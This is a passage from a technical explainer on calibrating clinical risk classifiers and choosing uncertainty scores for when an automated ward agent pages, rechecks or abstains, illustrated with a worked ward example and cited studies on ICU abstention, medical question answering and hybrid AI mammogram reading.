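Temperature scaling fails here because every prediction is too high. It can lower the 8% only by raising the 90%, and it leaves the 8% group just above the threshold, so the agent would still page for them. It suits a classifier that is overconfident or underconfident in all its predictions, and it is convenient with many classes because it never changes which one ranks first. Platt scaling suits a classifier that consistently overestimates or underestimates risk. Isotonic regression can follow patterns that the other two cannot, but its perfect match in the table is partly misleading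 because it copied the observed rates, including any chance variation in them.

Whether there is enough data for a method depends mainly on the number of events, not the number of patients. As a rough guide, a few dozen deteriorations are enough to fit one or two parameters, while isotonic regression needs several hundred spread over the range of scores. With too few, it produces large steps in estimated risk based on only a handful of patients. It also assigns a risk of exactly zero to every score below that of the lowest-scoring patient who deteriorated, so the agent will never page for patients with those scores, however harmful a missed deterioration would be.

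These corrections can greatly reduce calibration error. Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues found that isotonic regression reduced the median ECE of 24 models trained at Stanford from 0.32 to 0.014. The true improvement is probably a little smaller, given how they chose the corrections. The AUROC did not change, since the correction keeps patients in the same order. In *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026), isotonic regression cut the ECE of one kidney disease model from 0.345 to 0.022. Another model in that study started with an ECE of 0.016, and both corrections tested made it worse, so it is worth measuring the error before trying to fix it.

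### Calibration near the threshold

More than half of the ward classifier's ECE comes from patients with a predicted risk of 1%. Their observed rate is 0.4%, and the agent rightly stays silent at either figure. Only correcting the 8% row changes what the agent does. It stops paging for those 350 patients, which avoids 336 false pages but misses 14 more deteriorations. The positive predictive value roughly doubles, from 25% to 49%, but the total cost over ten days falls only from 1,250 to 1,180, because paging and silence cost nearly the same for patients close to the threshold. If the agent can request an infallible recheck at a cost of 0.3, it does so for predicted risks between 1.6% and 70%, and the correction changes none of its actions.

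Hu and Wu's *Calibration Error for Decision Making* (2024) gives an example in which a large calibration error does no harm. A forecaster predicts a 40% chance of rain on half the days and 60% on the other half, but it rains on 20% of the first group and 80% of the second. The ECE is 0.2, but anyone who takes an umbrella at 50% or above would make the same choices with the corrected forecasts of 20% and 80%. Hu and Wu propose measuring how much better the decisions would turn out if the predictions were first recalibrated. On the ward, that improvement is 70 over ten days, or 0.007 per patient-day.

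They also prove that this loss is at most twice the ECE for any decision whose payoffs lie between 0 and 1. On the ward, a missed patient carries a penalty of 19, so the limit becomes 2 × 0.0092 × 19, or about 0.35 per patient-day. The agent's total penalty is only 0.125, so a low ECE guarantees very little when one error is penalized this heavily.

Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*, argue that a classifier calibrated only at the threshold can still support the best decisions, as long as the event rate is above the threshold for predictions above it and below the threshold for predictions below it. This must hold at each predicted risk, not just on average on each side. A quarter of the ward agent's pages are for patients who deteriorate, far more than 5%, yet the agent should not page for the 8% group. If the harms of errors or the base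 rate are uncertain, Flores and colleagues recommend calibration over the whole range where the threshold might fall. A hospital that considers a missed patient as bad as 9 to 49 false pages would need good calibration from 2% to 10%.

*Calibrating Predictions to Decisions* (Zhao, Kim and colleagues, 2021) defines this idea formally. A predictor has decision calibration, for a given set of losses and decision rules, if the average loss calculated from its predictions equals the average loss that actually results. The user then knows that no rule designed for another loss in the set would do better, and can predict the loss from their decisions in advance. The uncorrected ward classifier doesn't allow that prediction, because its outputs imply a loss of about 2,230 over ten days, while the actual loss is 1,250.

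Decision calibration adds little when there are two outcomes, because ordinary calibration is achievable. It is more useful when a classifier distinguishes many diagnoses, because checking ordinary calibration for every combination of predicted probabilities can require exponentially more data as the number of classes grows. Zhao and colleagues show that decision calibration needs far less data if the user chooses among a limited number of actions. Their algorithm looks for the assignment of predictions to actions that produces the largest gaps between average predictions and outcomes, shifts the predictions to close those gaps, and repeats.

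They tested it on images of skin lesions in seven categories, with 500 randomly generated loss functions. Before the correction, the true loss in their treatment example was generally much greater than the predicted loss, and afterwards the two almost matched. The decisions improved only slightly, so the main gain was a reliable estimate of their loss.

### When the base rate changes

A calibrated classifier can become badly miscalibrated just because it is used where the condition is rarer. Developers can also cause this problem. Flores and colleagues note that they often train medical models on data with a more even balance of outcomes than occurs in use.

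Suppose a classifier is calibrated on patients of whom 10% deteriorate, and the hospital then uses it on the ward, where 2% do. The correction works on the odds, p / (1 − p):

New odds = old odds × (0.02 / 0.98) / (0.10 / 0.90) = old odds × 0.184

A patient with a predicted risk of 20% has odds of 0.25. Multiplying by 0.184 gives 0.046, which is a risk of 4.4%.

| Prediction at a 10% base rate | Corrected for a 2% base rate |
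|---|---|
| 5% | 1.0% |
| 10% | 2.0% |
| 20% | 4.4% |
| 22.3% | 5.0% |
| 50% | 15.5% |
| 90% | 62% |

Without the correction, an agent with a 5% threshold would page for every patient whose true risk is above about 1%, as if one missed patient were as bad as about 100 false pages. The hospital can either correct the probabilities or raise the threshold to 22.3%, but doing both would correct for the same change twice.

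The formula assumes label shift, meaning that only the proportion of patients who deteriorate has changed. Deteriorating patients must look the same to the classifier in both places, and so must stable ones. This assumption is doubtful if the 10% figure comes from intensive care, where even stable patients have more abnormal readings than those on a ward.

Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues tested the correction by training models on three hospitals and applying them to a fourth. Among the five comparisons where resistance rates differed by at least three percentage points, the correction improved calibration in four and lowered the average ECE from 0.061 to 0.037. They used the fourth hospital's actual resistance rate, which a new user would have to estimate. The remaining error suggests that more than the base rate differed between hospitals.

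*Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues, 2023) examined 30 medical image tasks and found that temperature scaling could not correct for a change in base rate. Adding a constant for each class and reweighting the calibration data to match the expected rates kept the calibration error close to zero. This method needed only an estimate of the new rates, and it reduced the expected cost of decisions by an average of 25% compared with no recalibration. Cut-offs tuned on the original data did not carry over to data with different rates.

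If the hospital has outcomes for a pilot group of its own patients, it can estimate the shift directly. *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift* (2026) adds one constant to every patient's log-odds, chosen so that the average prediction matches the observed rate in the pilot. On the ward, outcomes are known within a day or so, but for a two-year risk the hospital would have to wait or use old records.

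### Other changes in the data

Other changes are harder to correct because no simple formula describes them. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) fitted temperature scaling to clear satellite images and tested it on images with simulated cloud. Under heavy cloud, scaling barely changed the ECE, which was 0.400 before and 0.403 after, because the clear images contained no information about the effect of cloud. In a study of blood pressure estimates from light sensors, *Uncertainty Reliability Under Domain Shift* (2026) found that recalibration helped most on some of the more difficult outside datasets, but the benefit varied across datasets.

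Recalibration does not help if the classifier can no longer rank patients. In the kidney disease study, when the best-calibrated version of each of the five models was applied to a different set of patients, ECE rose by 0.67 to 0.75 and AUROC fell to between 0.48 and 0.58, where 0.5 is chance. The study describes this as a stress test, not a measure of clinical performance, but no adjustment of the probabilities could have made those models useful. A hospital should therefore check the ranking on its own patients before it recalibrates.

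*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) cites a finding by Li and Yang that recalibrating on as few as 50 labelled cases from the new setting can restore most of the lost calibration. Fifty is unlikely to be enough on the ward, where 50 patient-days include one deterioration on average and more than a third of samples of that size would include none. Recalibration also has to be repeated if patients or practices change after launch.

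### Rare conditions in intensive care

Good average calibration doesn't ensure that a classifier will abstain on the right cases. *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction* (Lechuga López, Shamout and Rudner, 2026) tested this on public intensive care data from a Boston hospital, with about 7,800 training examples, each pairing a patient's records with a chest X-ray. The models predicted which of 25 conditions each patient had. One used only the records, another only the X-rays, and three (MedFuse, DrFuse and MeTra) combined them. Each model abstained on the cases with the highest predictive entropy, and the researchers averaged its performance on the remaining cases over a range of cut-offs.

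If abstention works, performance should be better on the cases that remain. Instead, MedFuse's average AUROC fell from 0.739 to 0.705, and the other four models also got worse. The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which summarizes positive predictive value across different sensitivities, fell from 0.449 to 0.396 for MedFuse. The averages conceal a sharp divide between common and rare conditions:

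| Condition (MedFuse) | Share of patients | AUROC, all cases | AUROC with abstention | AUPRC, all cases | AUPRC with abstention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acute cerebrovascular disease | 8% | 0.856 | 0.560 | 0.432 | 0.075 |
| Diabetes with complications | 12% | 0.855 | 0.676 | 0.485 | 0.198 |
| Shock | 18% | 0.820 | 0.748 | 0.554 | 0.413 |
| Septicemia | 22% | 0.776 | 0.752 | 0.525 | 0.475 |
| Respiratory failure | 28% | 0.817 | 0.872 | 0.645 | 0.738 |
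| Congestive heart failure | 31% | 0.792 | 0.842 | 0.625 | 0.703 |

Abstention raised both measures for all nine conditions that affected more than 23% of patients, but lowered both for 15 of the 16 rarer conditions.

Lechuga López and colleagues attribute the failure to miscalibration that differs by class. MedFuse's ECE averaged only 2.1 percentage points overall, but it was 49 points among patients who had the condition and 9 among those who did not. Performance under abstention tended to be worse for conditions with higher calibration error among the patients who had them.

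An error calculated only among patients who have a rare condition will be large even for a calibrated model, which weakens that explanation. If 6.3% of patients have a condition and a model gives everyone a probability of 6.3%, it is perfectly calibrated, but its error among those who have the condition is about 94 points. MedFuse's error for the condition with that prevalence was 92. The measure therefore reflects how rarely the model gives these patients a high probability, as well as any miscalibration.

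The attempted remedies also cast doubt on calibration as the main cause. Temperature scaling left the AUROC with abstention at 0.705. Giving rare conditions more weight in training raised it to 0.764, even though overall ECE more than doubled, to 4.9 points. (The gains for individual conditions were rarely statistically significant.)

A simpler explanation is the use of entropy. Entropy is highest at 50%, and a model seldom gives a rare condition a probability much above that, so the patients it abstains on first tend to be those at highest risk. On the ward, too, if the agent abstained on the 300 patient-days with the highest entropy, it would set aside everyone with a predicted risk of 40% or 90%, including 146 of the 200 patients who deteriorate. This would be reasonable if a nurse saw them all promptly, but disastrous if abstaining meant that nobody was told about them.

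## Predictive entropy and other uncertainty scores

On the ward, abstaining on the highest-entropy cases sets aside the sickest patients because of how entropy is calculated. For a predicted distribution p over K labels,

H(p) = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + … + p_K log₂ p_K)

The entropy is in bits, and its maximum for K labels is log₂ K. Dividing by log₂ K gives a normalized entropy between 0 and 1, which can be compared across classifiers with different numbers of labels. With two labels the maximum is 1 bit, so normalizing doesn't change the value. A risk of 50% has an entropy of 1 bit, a risk of 11% has 0.50 bits and a risk of 8% has 0.40 bits.

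With two labels, p and 1 − p have the same entropy, so an entropy cut-off only defines a symmetric band of probabilities around 50%. An agent that abstains when entropy exceeds 0.5 bits abstains whenever the predicted risk is between 11% and 89%, and treats all other predictions as confident.

### Entropy gates and cost gates

Suppose the ward agent uses this gate and accepts the more likely label whenever entropy is below 0.5 bits. For a patient with a calibrated risk of 8%, entropy is 0.40 bits and the more likely label is "stable", so the agent treats the case as a confident negative and does not act. But at the ward's cost ratio of 19 the action threshold is 5%, so the agent should have acted, and it would make the same mistake under Chow's simple rule.

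Changing the cut-off doesn't solve the problem. With a cut-off of 0.29 bits, the band runs from 5% to 95%. The agent no longer dismisses the patient at 8%, but it also doesn't send the page for a patient at 90%. The best range for rechecks on this ward is 1.6% to 70%. No single entropy cut-off can produce that range, because entropy is 0.12 bits at the bottom and 0.88 bits at the top.

Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, derive the measure of uncertainty from the decision itself, an idea they trace to work by DeGroot in 1962. They find the action with the lowest expected loss and use that loss as the measure. If the action is to state a probability distribution and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the true outcome, the measure is entropy. If the action is to guess a number and the loss is the squared error,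 it is variance. For an agent that can only page or stay silent, it is the smaller of 19p and 1 − p:

| Risk | Entropy (bits) | Maximum probability | Variance, p(1 − p) | Expected cost of the better action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.08 | 99% | 0.01 | 0.19 (silence) |
| 5% | 0.29 | 95% | 0.05 | 0.95 (either) |
| 8% | 0.40 | 92% | 0.07 | 0.92 (page) |
| 11% | 0.50 | 89% | 0.10 | 0.89 (page) |
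| 50% | 1.00 | 50% | 0.25 | 0.50 (page) |
| 90% | 0.47 | 90% | 0.09 | 0.10 (page) |

Entropy, maximum probability and variance always rank two-label cases in the same order, so the choice between them doesn't matter once the cut-offs match. Expected cost ranks the cases differently. It peaks at 5%, so a patient at 8% is a harder case for this agent than one at 50%, who clearly needs a page. Setting a cut-off on the last column at 0.3, the cost of an infallible recheck, gives the correct recheck range, which no entropy cut-off can do.

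With more than two labels, entropy and maximum probability can disagree. Suppose a classifier assigns probabilities of 60%, 40%, 0% and 0% to four diagnoses for one patient, and 70%, 10%, 10% and 10% for another. The entropies are 0.97 and 1.36 bits, so by entropy the second prediction is less certain, even though its top diagnosis is less likely to be wrong. If all wrong diagnoses are equally bad, maximum probability is the better score for deciding when to answer. Entropy may be more useful to a doctor who has to rule out every alternative, since the second prediction leaves three alternatives instead of one. *Uncertainty Quantification with Proper Scoring Rules* (2025) and *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (2025) also recommend matching the score to the loss in selective prediction, where performance depends on the order in which the system sets cases aside.

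Entropy is therefore a reasonable basis for deciding when to recheck if errors are about equally harmful, or if there are many labels and nobody has estimated the harm of each possible confusion between them. It also suits an agent that rechecks cases to gain as much information as possible, for example to label new training data. When one error is much worse than the other, the agent should use expected loss instead. On the ward, an infallible recheck reduces expected loss by 0.65 for a patient at 5%, but by only 0.20 for a patient at 50%.

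An agent can use expected loss to decide whether to page a clinician, and entropy only to decide whether the page names a likely cause. It first works out whether staying silent, rechecking or paging has the lowest expected loss given the patient's risk. If paging does, it then calculates the entropy over possible causes. If the probabilities are 90% for sepsis and 5% each for bleeding and a blood clot in the lung, the entropy is 0.57 bits, and the page can name sepsis as the likely cause. If each has a probability of one third, the entropy is 1.58 bits, and the page should leave the cause open.

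### Ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout

A single model's output doesn't show how much the prediction would change if the training data had been slightly different. Kompa and colleagues resampled a public heart disease dataset 1,000 times and trained a model on each sample. One patient's risk was 55%, with a standard deviation of 7.6 percentage points across the models, and another's was 65%, with a standard deviation of 15.3 points. The second estimate varied twice as much, yet its entropy is slightly lower (0.93 bits compared with 0.99). Kompa and colleagues suggest gathering more information about the second patient before making a decision.

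Training a large neural network 1,000 times is rarely practical. A deep ensemble instead trains a few networks, often five, from different random starting points and averages their predictions. Monte Carlo dropout needs only one network. It takes dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off some of the network's units, and leaves it on during prediction. Running the same case many times then produces a set of slightly different predictions.

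*Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026), a survey of these methods, describes deep ensembles as the gold standard, although their advantage shrinks once the individual networks are well calibrated. Dropout tends to underestimate uncertainty, especially for cases far from the training data, because it produces variations on a single solution, whereas networks with different starting points tend to reach different solutions. Its estimate also depends on the share of units switched off. However, dropout does not require training and storing several networks.

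With several predictions for the same case, total entropy splits into two parts:

Entropy of the average prediction = average entropy of the individual predictions + mutual information

The average entropy of the individual predictions, or expected entropy, is high when each model is unsure. Mutual information is high when the models disagree. Suppose five models assess two ward patients:

| Risks from the five models | Average risk | Total entropy | Expected entropy | Mutual information |
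|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20%, 20%, 20%, 20%, 20% | 20% | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0 |
| 1%, 1%, 1%, 1%, 96% | 20% | 0.72 | 0.11 | 0.61 |

Both patients have the same average risk and total entropy. When all five models give 20%, the uncertainty is usually interpreted as aleatoric, meaning that the case is ambiguous. On this interpretation, one in five similar patients deteriorated, and more training data of the same kind would not help. When one model gives 96% and the others 1%, the uncertainty is probably epistemic, meaning that the case is unfamiliar and the training data did not determine what the models should predict. A nurse's recheck could help with either patient, but only the disagreement suggests that the 20% may be badly wrong.

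### Criticism of the split

Researchers have questioned whether the two parts measure what their names suggest. *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Wimmer, Sale and colleagues, 2022) identified inconsistencies in both measures and questioned whether total uncertainty is their sum. For example, according to a summary of that work in *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026), mutual information is not at its highest when a model is completely ignorant. The 2026 paper also cites a finding by Tomov and colleagues that existing estimates of epistemic uncertainty become almost random when the data are substantially ambiguous. This is a serious concern for a hospital, because patients with similar charts often have different outcomes.

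The decomposition of predictive entropy into expected entropy and mutual information also has an arithmetical limit, which Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues (2026) analyzed in *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition*. With N models, some combinations of the two quantities are impossible when expected entropy is below 1/N bits, or 0.2 bits for five models. When the models are very confident, mutual information must be smaller than expected entropy.

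Most ward patients have a low predicted risk. If five models give a patient an average risk of 1%, total entropy is 0.08 bits. Mutual information, which measures the models' disagreement, can then be at most about 0.02 bits, when four models give 0% and the fifth gives 5%. Using twenty models would raise this limit to about 0.04 bits. A cut-off on mutual information that works for higher-risk patients would therefore miss nearly all the patients the agent wrongly considers safe, who are the ones it most needs to catch.

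Christensen and colleagues also tested image classifiers with 4 million to 41 million parameters. As the models grew, mutual information fell to about 20% of total entropy. Contrary to the usual interpretation, expected entropy was often better than mutual information at detecting images from categories absent from the training data. Adding models to the ensemble increased the share of mutual information but didn't clearly separate the two measures.

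Epistemic uncertainty may not disappear with more data. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) distinguishes uncertainty that more of the same data would remove from uncertainty that requires a different kind of data. For example, if models disagree about patients on a new drug, more records from before its introduction won't resolve the disagreement. Bickford Smith and colleagues argue that mutual information can be a very inaccurate estimate of how much uncertainty unlimited data would remove, though it is still useful for choosing which data to collect. An agent can reasonably treat disagreement as a reason to request a recheck, but low mutual information is weak evidence that a prediction is safe.

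### Scores for unfamiliar cases

All these scores depend on the models' predicted probabilities, so none replaces the separate filter for novel cases that Hendrickx and colleagues describe. Out-of-distribution scores can serve as that filter. Mahalanobis distance measures how far a case lies from the center of each class in the network's internal features, adjusted for each class's spread. The energy score combines the network's raw outputs before they are converted to probabilities, a step that discards their overall size.

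| Score | What it measures | What it needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum probability | Confidence in the top label | One model | Ignores how the remaining probability is spread |
| Predictive entropy | Spread over all labels | One model | Mixes ambiguity with unfamiliarity |
| Variance across models | Instability of the estimate | Several predictions per case | Low if all models make the same mistake |
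| Mutual information | Disagreement between models | Several predictions per case | Always small when the average risk is near zero |
| Mahalanobis distance | Distance from the training data | Internal features and training data | Doesn't detect ambiguity in familiar cases |
| Energy | Overall strength of the raw outputs | Raw outputs | Has no direct meaning as a probability of error |

Gillis and Trappenberg warn that predictive entropy can be misleading as an out-of-distribution score, because it is also high for familiar but ambiguous cases. They rate some methods that measure distance or density in a single network's features as highly as deep ensembles for detecting unfamiliar inputs, with much less computation. How well these methods work can depend on how the network was designed and trained, so a hospital would need to test them on its own unusual patients.

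Within the cost-based rule, the agent can use such a score to check a decision to stay silent. If the patient's estimated risk is below 1.6% but the case is far from the training data, the agent requests a recheck, because the estimate may be meaningless. If the estimated risk is high enough for a page, the agent pages regardless of the score.

A more elaborate score may not be worth the effort for familiar cases. *Estimating deep learning model uncertainty of breast lesion classification* (Verboom, Kroes and colleagues, 2024) compared two scores on 6,477 suspicious regions in mammograms. The researchers ran the network repeatedly while randomly skipping layers, then calculated the variance of the outputs and the entropy of their average. At the radiologists' specificity, the network's sensitivity was 92.1% over all regions and about 97% in the more certain half by either score.

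### An entropy gate for medical questions

Hossain, Nipu and colleagues (2025), in *MedBayes-Lite*, tested an entropy gate on models that answer multiple-choice medical questions. (Free-text answers need other scores, because different wordings can have the same meaning.) The system runs a model 15 times with dropout on, averages the predictions, applies temperature scaling and accepts the top answer only if

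C(p) = 1 − H(p) / log K ≥ τ

C(p) is 1 minus the normalized entropy, and the user chooses the cut-off τ. With two labels and τ = 0.5, this is the same as the 0.5-bit entropy cut-off under which the patient with a predicted probability of 8% was dismissed.

The main test used 3,683 questions from medical entrance exams, each with four options. Hossain and colleagues counted an error as harmful if it was wrong, had a confidence of at least 0.8 and concerned a high-severity topic, which they identified by keywords. For a model named PubMedBERT, the results were:

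| | Calibration error (ECE) | Coverage | Accuracy of accepted answers | Harmful errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.255 | 54% | 57% | 5.6% |
| Temperature scaling only | 0.081 | 22% | 72% | 1.2% |
| MedBayes-Lite | 0.023 | 10% | 82% | 0.3% |

At a confidence cut-off of 0.7, MedBayes-Lite accepts far fewer answers than the original model, but those it accepts are much more accurate. However, it is no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Its selective risk, averaged over all levels of coverage, was 0.392, compared with 0.376 for the original model (lower is better). Raising the original model's cut-off until it answered only 10% of questions would give similar accuracy. MedBayes-Lite's confidence scores are better calibrated, so a cut-off chosen in advance behaves more as intended. Temperature scaling provides most of this improvement in calibration with a single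 run of the model.

Hossain and colleagues consider their strongest result to be on questions from a different exam, for US medical licensing. The original models made harmful errors on about 21% of these questions. MedBayes-Lite reduced this to 0.2% or less by deferring almost every question, which would leave nearly all the work to people. Coverage was 2.6% for PubMedBERT and 0.2% for another model, BioBERT, and only 14% of BioBERT's accepted answers were right.

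The gate also missed numerical errors, which matter in medicine. Altering numbers such as vital signs in 300 questions barely changed average confidence, while adding a contradictory symptom reduced it by 0.033. An agent that relies on this score therefore needs a separate check for implausible measurements. On another dataset, where the models were already well calibrated, MedBayes-Lite brought no benefit, and deep ensembles were better at ranking answers by reliability.

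### Mammograms read by AI alone

Entropy has been more useful in breast screening, where a deferred case goes to two radiologists. Verboom's group followed its 2024 comparison with a larger study in *Radiology*. According to the Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025), the study covered 41,469 mammography exams of 15,522 women in Utrecht between 2003 and 2018. The women had 332 cancers found at screening and 34 found between screening rounds.

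*AI Guided Hybrid Reading Maintains Mammography Accuracy* tested eight uncertainty scores for a model that reads mammograms. The model finds suspicious regions, estimates whether each is malignant and combines the results into a score from 1 to 100 for the whole exam. Each uncertainty score was calculated from repeated runs with dropout or from the probability of malignancy itself, using either the most suspicious region or all regions. If uncertainty was above a cut-off, two radiologists read the exam. Otherwise the model decided alone whether to recall the woman for further tests.

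The researchers chose both cut-offs on half of the women and tested them on the other half. They looked for the smallest share of exams that radiologists would have to read without detecting fewer cancers or recalling more women than standard double reading. Only three of the eight scores allowed any such split. The best was the entropy of the average malignancy probability for the most suspicious region:

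| | Standard double reading | Hybrid reading |
|---|---|---|
| Exams read by radiologists | 100% | 61.9% |
| Women recalled per 1,000 exams | 23.9 | 23.6 |
| Cancers detected per 1,000 exams | 6.7 | 6.6 |

The AI could not have replaced the radiologists on every exam. AJMC's *AI Assisted Mammogram Readings Reduce Radiologist Workload, Maintain Performance* reports that at the specificity of double reading, the AI's sensitivity was 61.6%, compared with 72.3% for the radiologists. To detect as many cancers as they did, it would have needed to recall 52.8 women per 1,000. On the 38% of exams where its predictions were classed as certain, however, its sensitivity was 85.4%, close to the radiologists' 88.9%. Its AUROC was 0.96 on those exams and 0.87 on the others.

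Entropy did not fail here as it did in the intensive care study by Lechuga López and colleagues, although cancer is even rarer in screening than deterioration is on the ward. One likely reason is that the researchers tuned the gate to preserve cancer detection, so the cut-off takes into account the harm of missing a cancer. Another is that the results include the radiologists' decisions on deferred exams, while the intensive care study measured only the cases that the model kept.

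The researchers also tried a scheme that ignored uncertainty and sent exams to radiologists based on the malignancy score alone. Radiologists would have had to read 91.1% of exams to maintain performance. This comparison may overstate the value of the uncertainty score, because the hybrid scheme also lets the AI recall women whose cancers radiologists would have missed. If the AI can only dismiss exams, it can miss cancers that radiologists would have found but can't detect any extra ones.

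The hybrid scheme would have missed one cancer that screening had found. A 52-year-old woman had ductal carcinoma in situ, an early cancer confined to the milk ducts. Her first radiologist saw nothing abnormal, the second saw a suspicious finding, and arbitration led to her recall. The AI gave her exam a malignancy score of 30, low enough to dismiss it, and an uncertainty of 0.57, low enough to count as certain. Two women with invasive cancers also had scores low enough for dismissal, 40 and 44, but their uncertainties were 0.86 and 0.98, so radiologists would have read their exams.

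About 19% of the recalls in the hybrid scheme came from the AI alone, and most women prefer at least one radiologist to read their mammogram. Reviewing these recalls would add only about 4.5 exams per 1,000 to radiologists' workload, since nearly all the reduction in workload comes from exams that the AI classifies as normal.

Because the study used old records, the radiologists never worked under the hybrid scheme, and their behavior might change if they saw only the uncertain exams. Those exams may also take longer to read, so reading 38% fewer exams may not cut reading time by 38%. Women with dense breasts were more likely to have an uncertain result. In *Hybrid AI reading shows success in breast cancer screening*, Verboom told Allegretto that radiologists also made more mistakes on the exams where the AI was uncertain. When the AI would have recalled a woman but the radiologists did not,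 the records contain no immediate follow-up tests to show whether the AI was right, only any cancer found in the next two years.

All the exams came from one screening unit and one manufacturer's machines. In an interview with AJMC (2025), Verboom said the numbers would probably differ in the United States, where only one radiologist usually reads each exam. Her group is planning a prospective study.

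## Updating a belief over time before acting

The hybrid scheme for mammograms makes one decision per exam. A ward agent may get a new score for the same patient every hour, so it can also wait for the next score before acting. To do this well, it needs a way to combine the scores into a single belief.

### From scores to a belief

Because a calibrated probability already includes the base rate, or prior, the agent has to divide the prior out before it combines two scores. What remains is the chart's own contribution, called the likelihood ratio. It measures how much more probable the readings are in a deteriorating patient than in a stable one:

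Likelihood ratio = [p / (1 − p)] / [prior / (1 − prior)]

A probability of 9.3% has odds of 0.102 and the ward's 2% prior has odds of 0.0204, so the ratio is 5. The agent then multiplies its current odds by the ratio of each new signal. Suppose a patient has two independent signals, one from vital signs and one from a blood test, and each has a ratio of 5:

| Evidence so far | Odds | Belief |
|---|---|---|
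| None | 0.0204 | 2% |
| One signal | 0.102 | 9% |
| Two signals | 0.510 | 34% |

Averaging the two scores would leave the belief at 9%. Multiplying their odds without dividing out the prior would give 1%, because the agent would count the ward's low base rate twice. If a nurse's recheck is right nine times in ten, the agent should request one when its belief is between 2.3% and 21%. It therefore stays silent at 2%, requests a recheck at 9% and pages at 34%.

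### Overlapping evidence

Multiplying the ratios is valid only if the signals are independent once we know the patient's condition. Hourly scores rarely are, because most of the chart at 3 p.m. was already there at 2 p.m. If no new data arrives, each later score repeats the first, and the belief should stay at 9%. An agent that multiplies anyway reaches 34% after two hours, 72% after three and 93% after four.

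*Improving sepsis prediction in intensive care with SepsisAI* (Gupta, Chauhan and colleagues, 2024) describes a neural network that reads four hours of data at a time, so consecutive hourly inputs share three of their four hours. The network also carries laboratory results forward for up to 24 hours, so one odd blood test can influence a whole day of scores.

The correct ratio for a second score is its probability in deteriorating patients divided by its probability in stable ones, both given the first score. Suppose past records show that a high score follows another high score 80% of the time in deteriorating patients and 60% of the time in stable ones. A second high score then has a ratio of 1.33 and raises the belief from 9% to 12%. If the classifier already reads the patient's whole history, the agent should replace the old belief with the latest output instead of multiplying the old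 odds by a ratio.

### A condition that can change

Simple multiplication also assumes that the patient's condition stays the same. A hidden Markov filter drops this assumption by updating in two steps. It first predicts how the condition may have changed since the last observation, then corrects the prediction using the new one:

Predicted belief in state s′ = sum over states s of (chance of moving from s to s′) × (old belief in s)

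New belief in s′ = (chance of the observation in s′) × (predicted belief in s′) / total

The total is the sum of the numerators over all states, so the new beliefs add up to 1. In *Belief-State Engine*, Chattopadhayay and Halder (2026) stress that both steps are necessary when the state can change, and admit that an earlier version of their algorithm left out the prediction step.

Suppose that each hour a stable patient has a 0.1% chance of starting to deteriorate and a deteriorating one has a 5% chance of recovering. About 2% of patients are then deteriorating at any time. If the agent's belief that a patient is deteriorating is 34% and no new information arrives, it falls to 19% after 12 hours and 11% after 24, because old evidence counts for less as time passes.

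The prediction step also keeps the agent from becoming too sure that a patient is safe. If 24 hourly readings each halve the odds and are followed by a run of signals with a likelihood ratio of 5, it takes 11 of those signals to bring the belief back above 5% without the prediction step, but only three with it, because the filter always assigns some probability to a recent change.

### How repetition multiplies false triggers

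An agent that checks more often has more chances to be wrong. If it has a 2% chance of a false trigger each hour, and the hours are independent, the chance of at least one in a day is

1 − 0.98²⁴ = 0.38, or 38%

On the ward, a rate of 0.02 false alarms per patient-hour would produce about 470 false pages a day for 980 stable patients. To keep each patient's daily chance of a false page at 5%, as in the original example, the hourly rate would have to be about 0.2%.

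The total of 470 pages is the same whether or not the errors are independent from hour to hour, but the number of patients affected changes. If the same patients triggered the agent every hour, only 2% of stable patients would be affected, with 24 pages each. Real wards are probably somewhere between this case and full independence.

*From Sentiment to Signal* gives a similar calculation for a 20-bed intensive care unit that scores each patient six times a day. If 5% of scores trigger an alert, the unit gets six alerts a day, and at a positive predictive value of 20%, about five of them are false.

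### Persistence rules, off-thresholds and silent periods

A common remedy is to require several high scores before acting. *Anomaly Detection in Wind Turbines* uses a strict version, in which the alarm turns on after n abnormal readings in a row and turns off after n normal ones. If errors are independent and occur in 2% of hours, requiring two in a row cuts a patient's daily chance of a false page from 38% to about 0.9%. The rule helps much less when errors persist. If half of all false readings recur an hour later, both readings in a given pair of consecutive hours are false 1% of the time instead of 0.04%.

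Short delays are most useful against brief fluctuations. *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds* reports that 87% of oxygen alarms in a Kenyan neonatal unit lasted 30 seconds or less, and cites Welch and colleagues' finding that a 15-second delay can cut alarms by 70%. But longer delays do not guarantee accuracy. *From perception to response* describes a wearable monitor for ward patients that required at least 14 minutes of abnormal readings before alerting. Reviewers judged 33 of its 94 physiological alerts true, 41 false and 20 unclear.

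Gupta and colleagues used a more tolerant rule for sepsis. Their system issues a warning whenever the predicted probability passes 50%, and an alert when there have been three warnings within five hours. They tested it on 864 intensive care patients:

| | Any warning | Three warnings in five hours |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 93.1% | 88.2% |
| Specificity | 80.1% | 96.8% |
| Positive predictive value | 82.4% | 96.5% |
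| Median time before sepsis began | 6 hours | 4 hours |

The reported share of false alarms fell from 21.4% to 3.2%, although the predictive values in the table imply 17.6% and 3.5%. The reduction is large either way, but half of these patients had sepsis. In a second test, where about 7% did, 70% of the alerts were correct.

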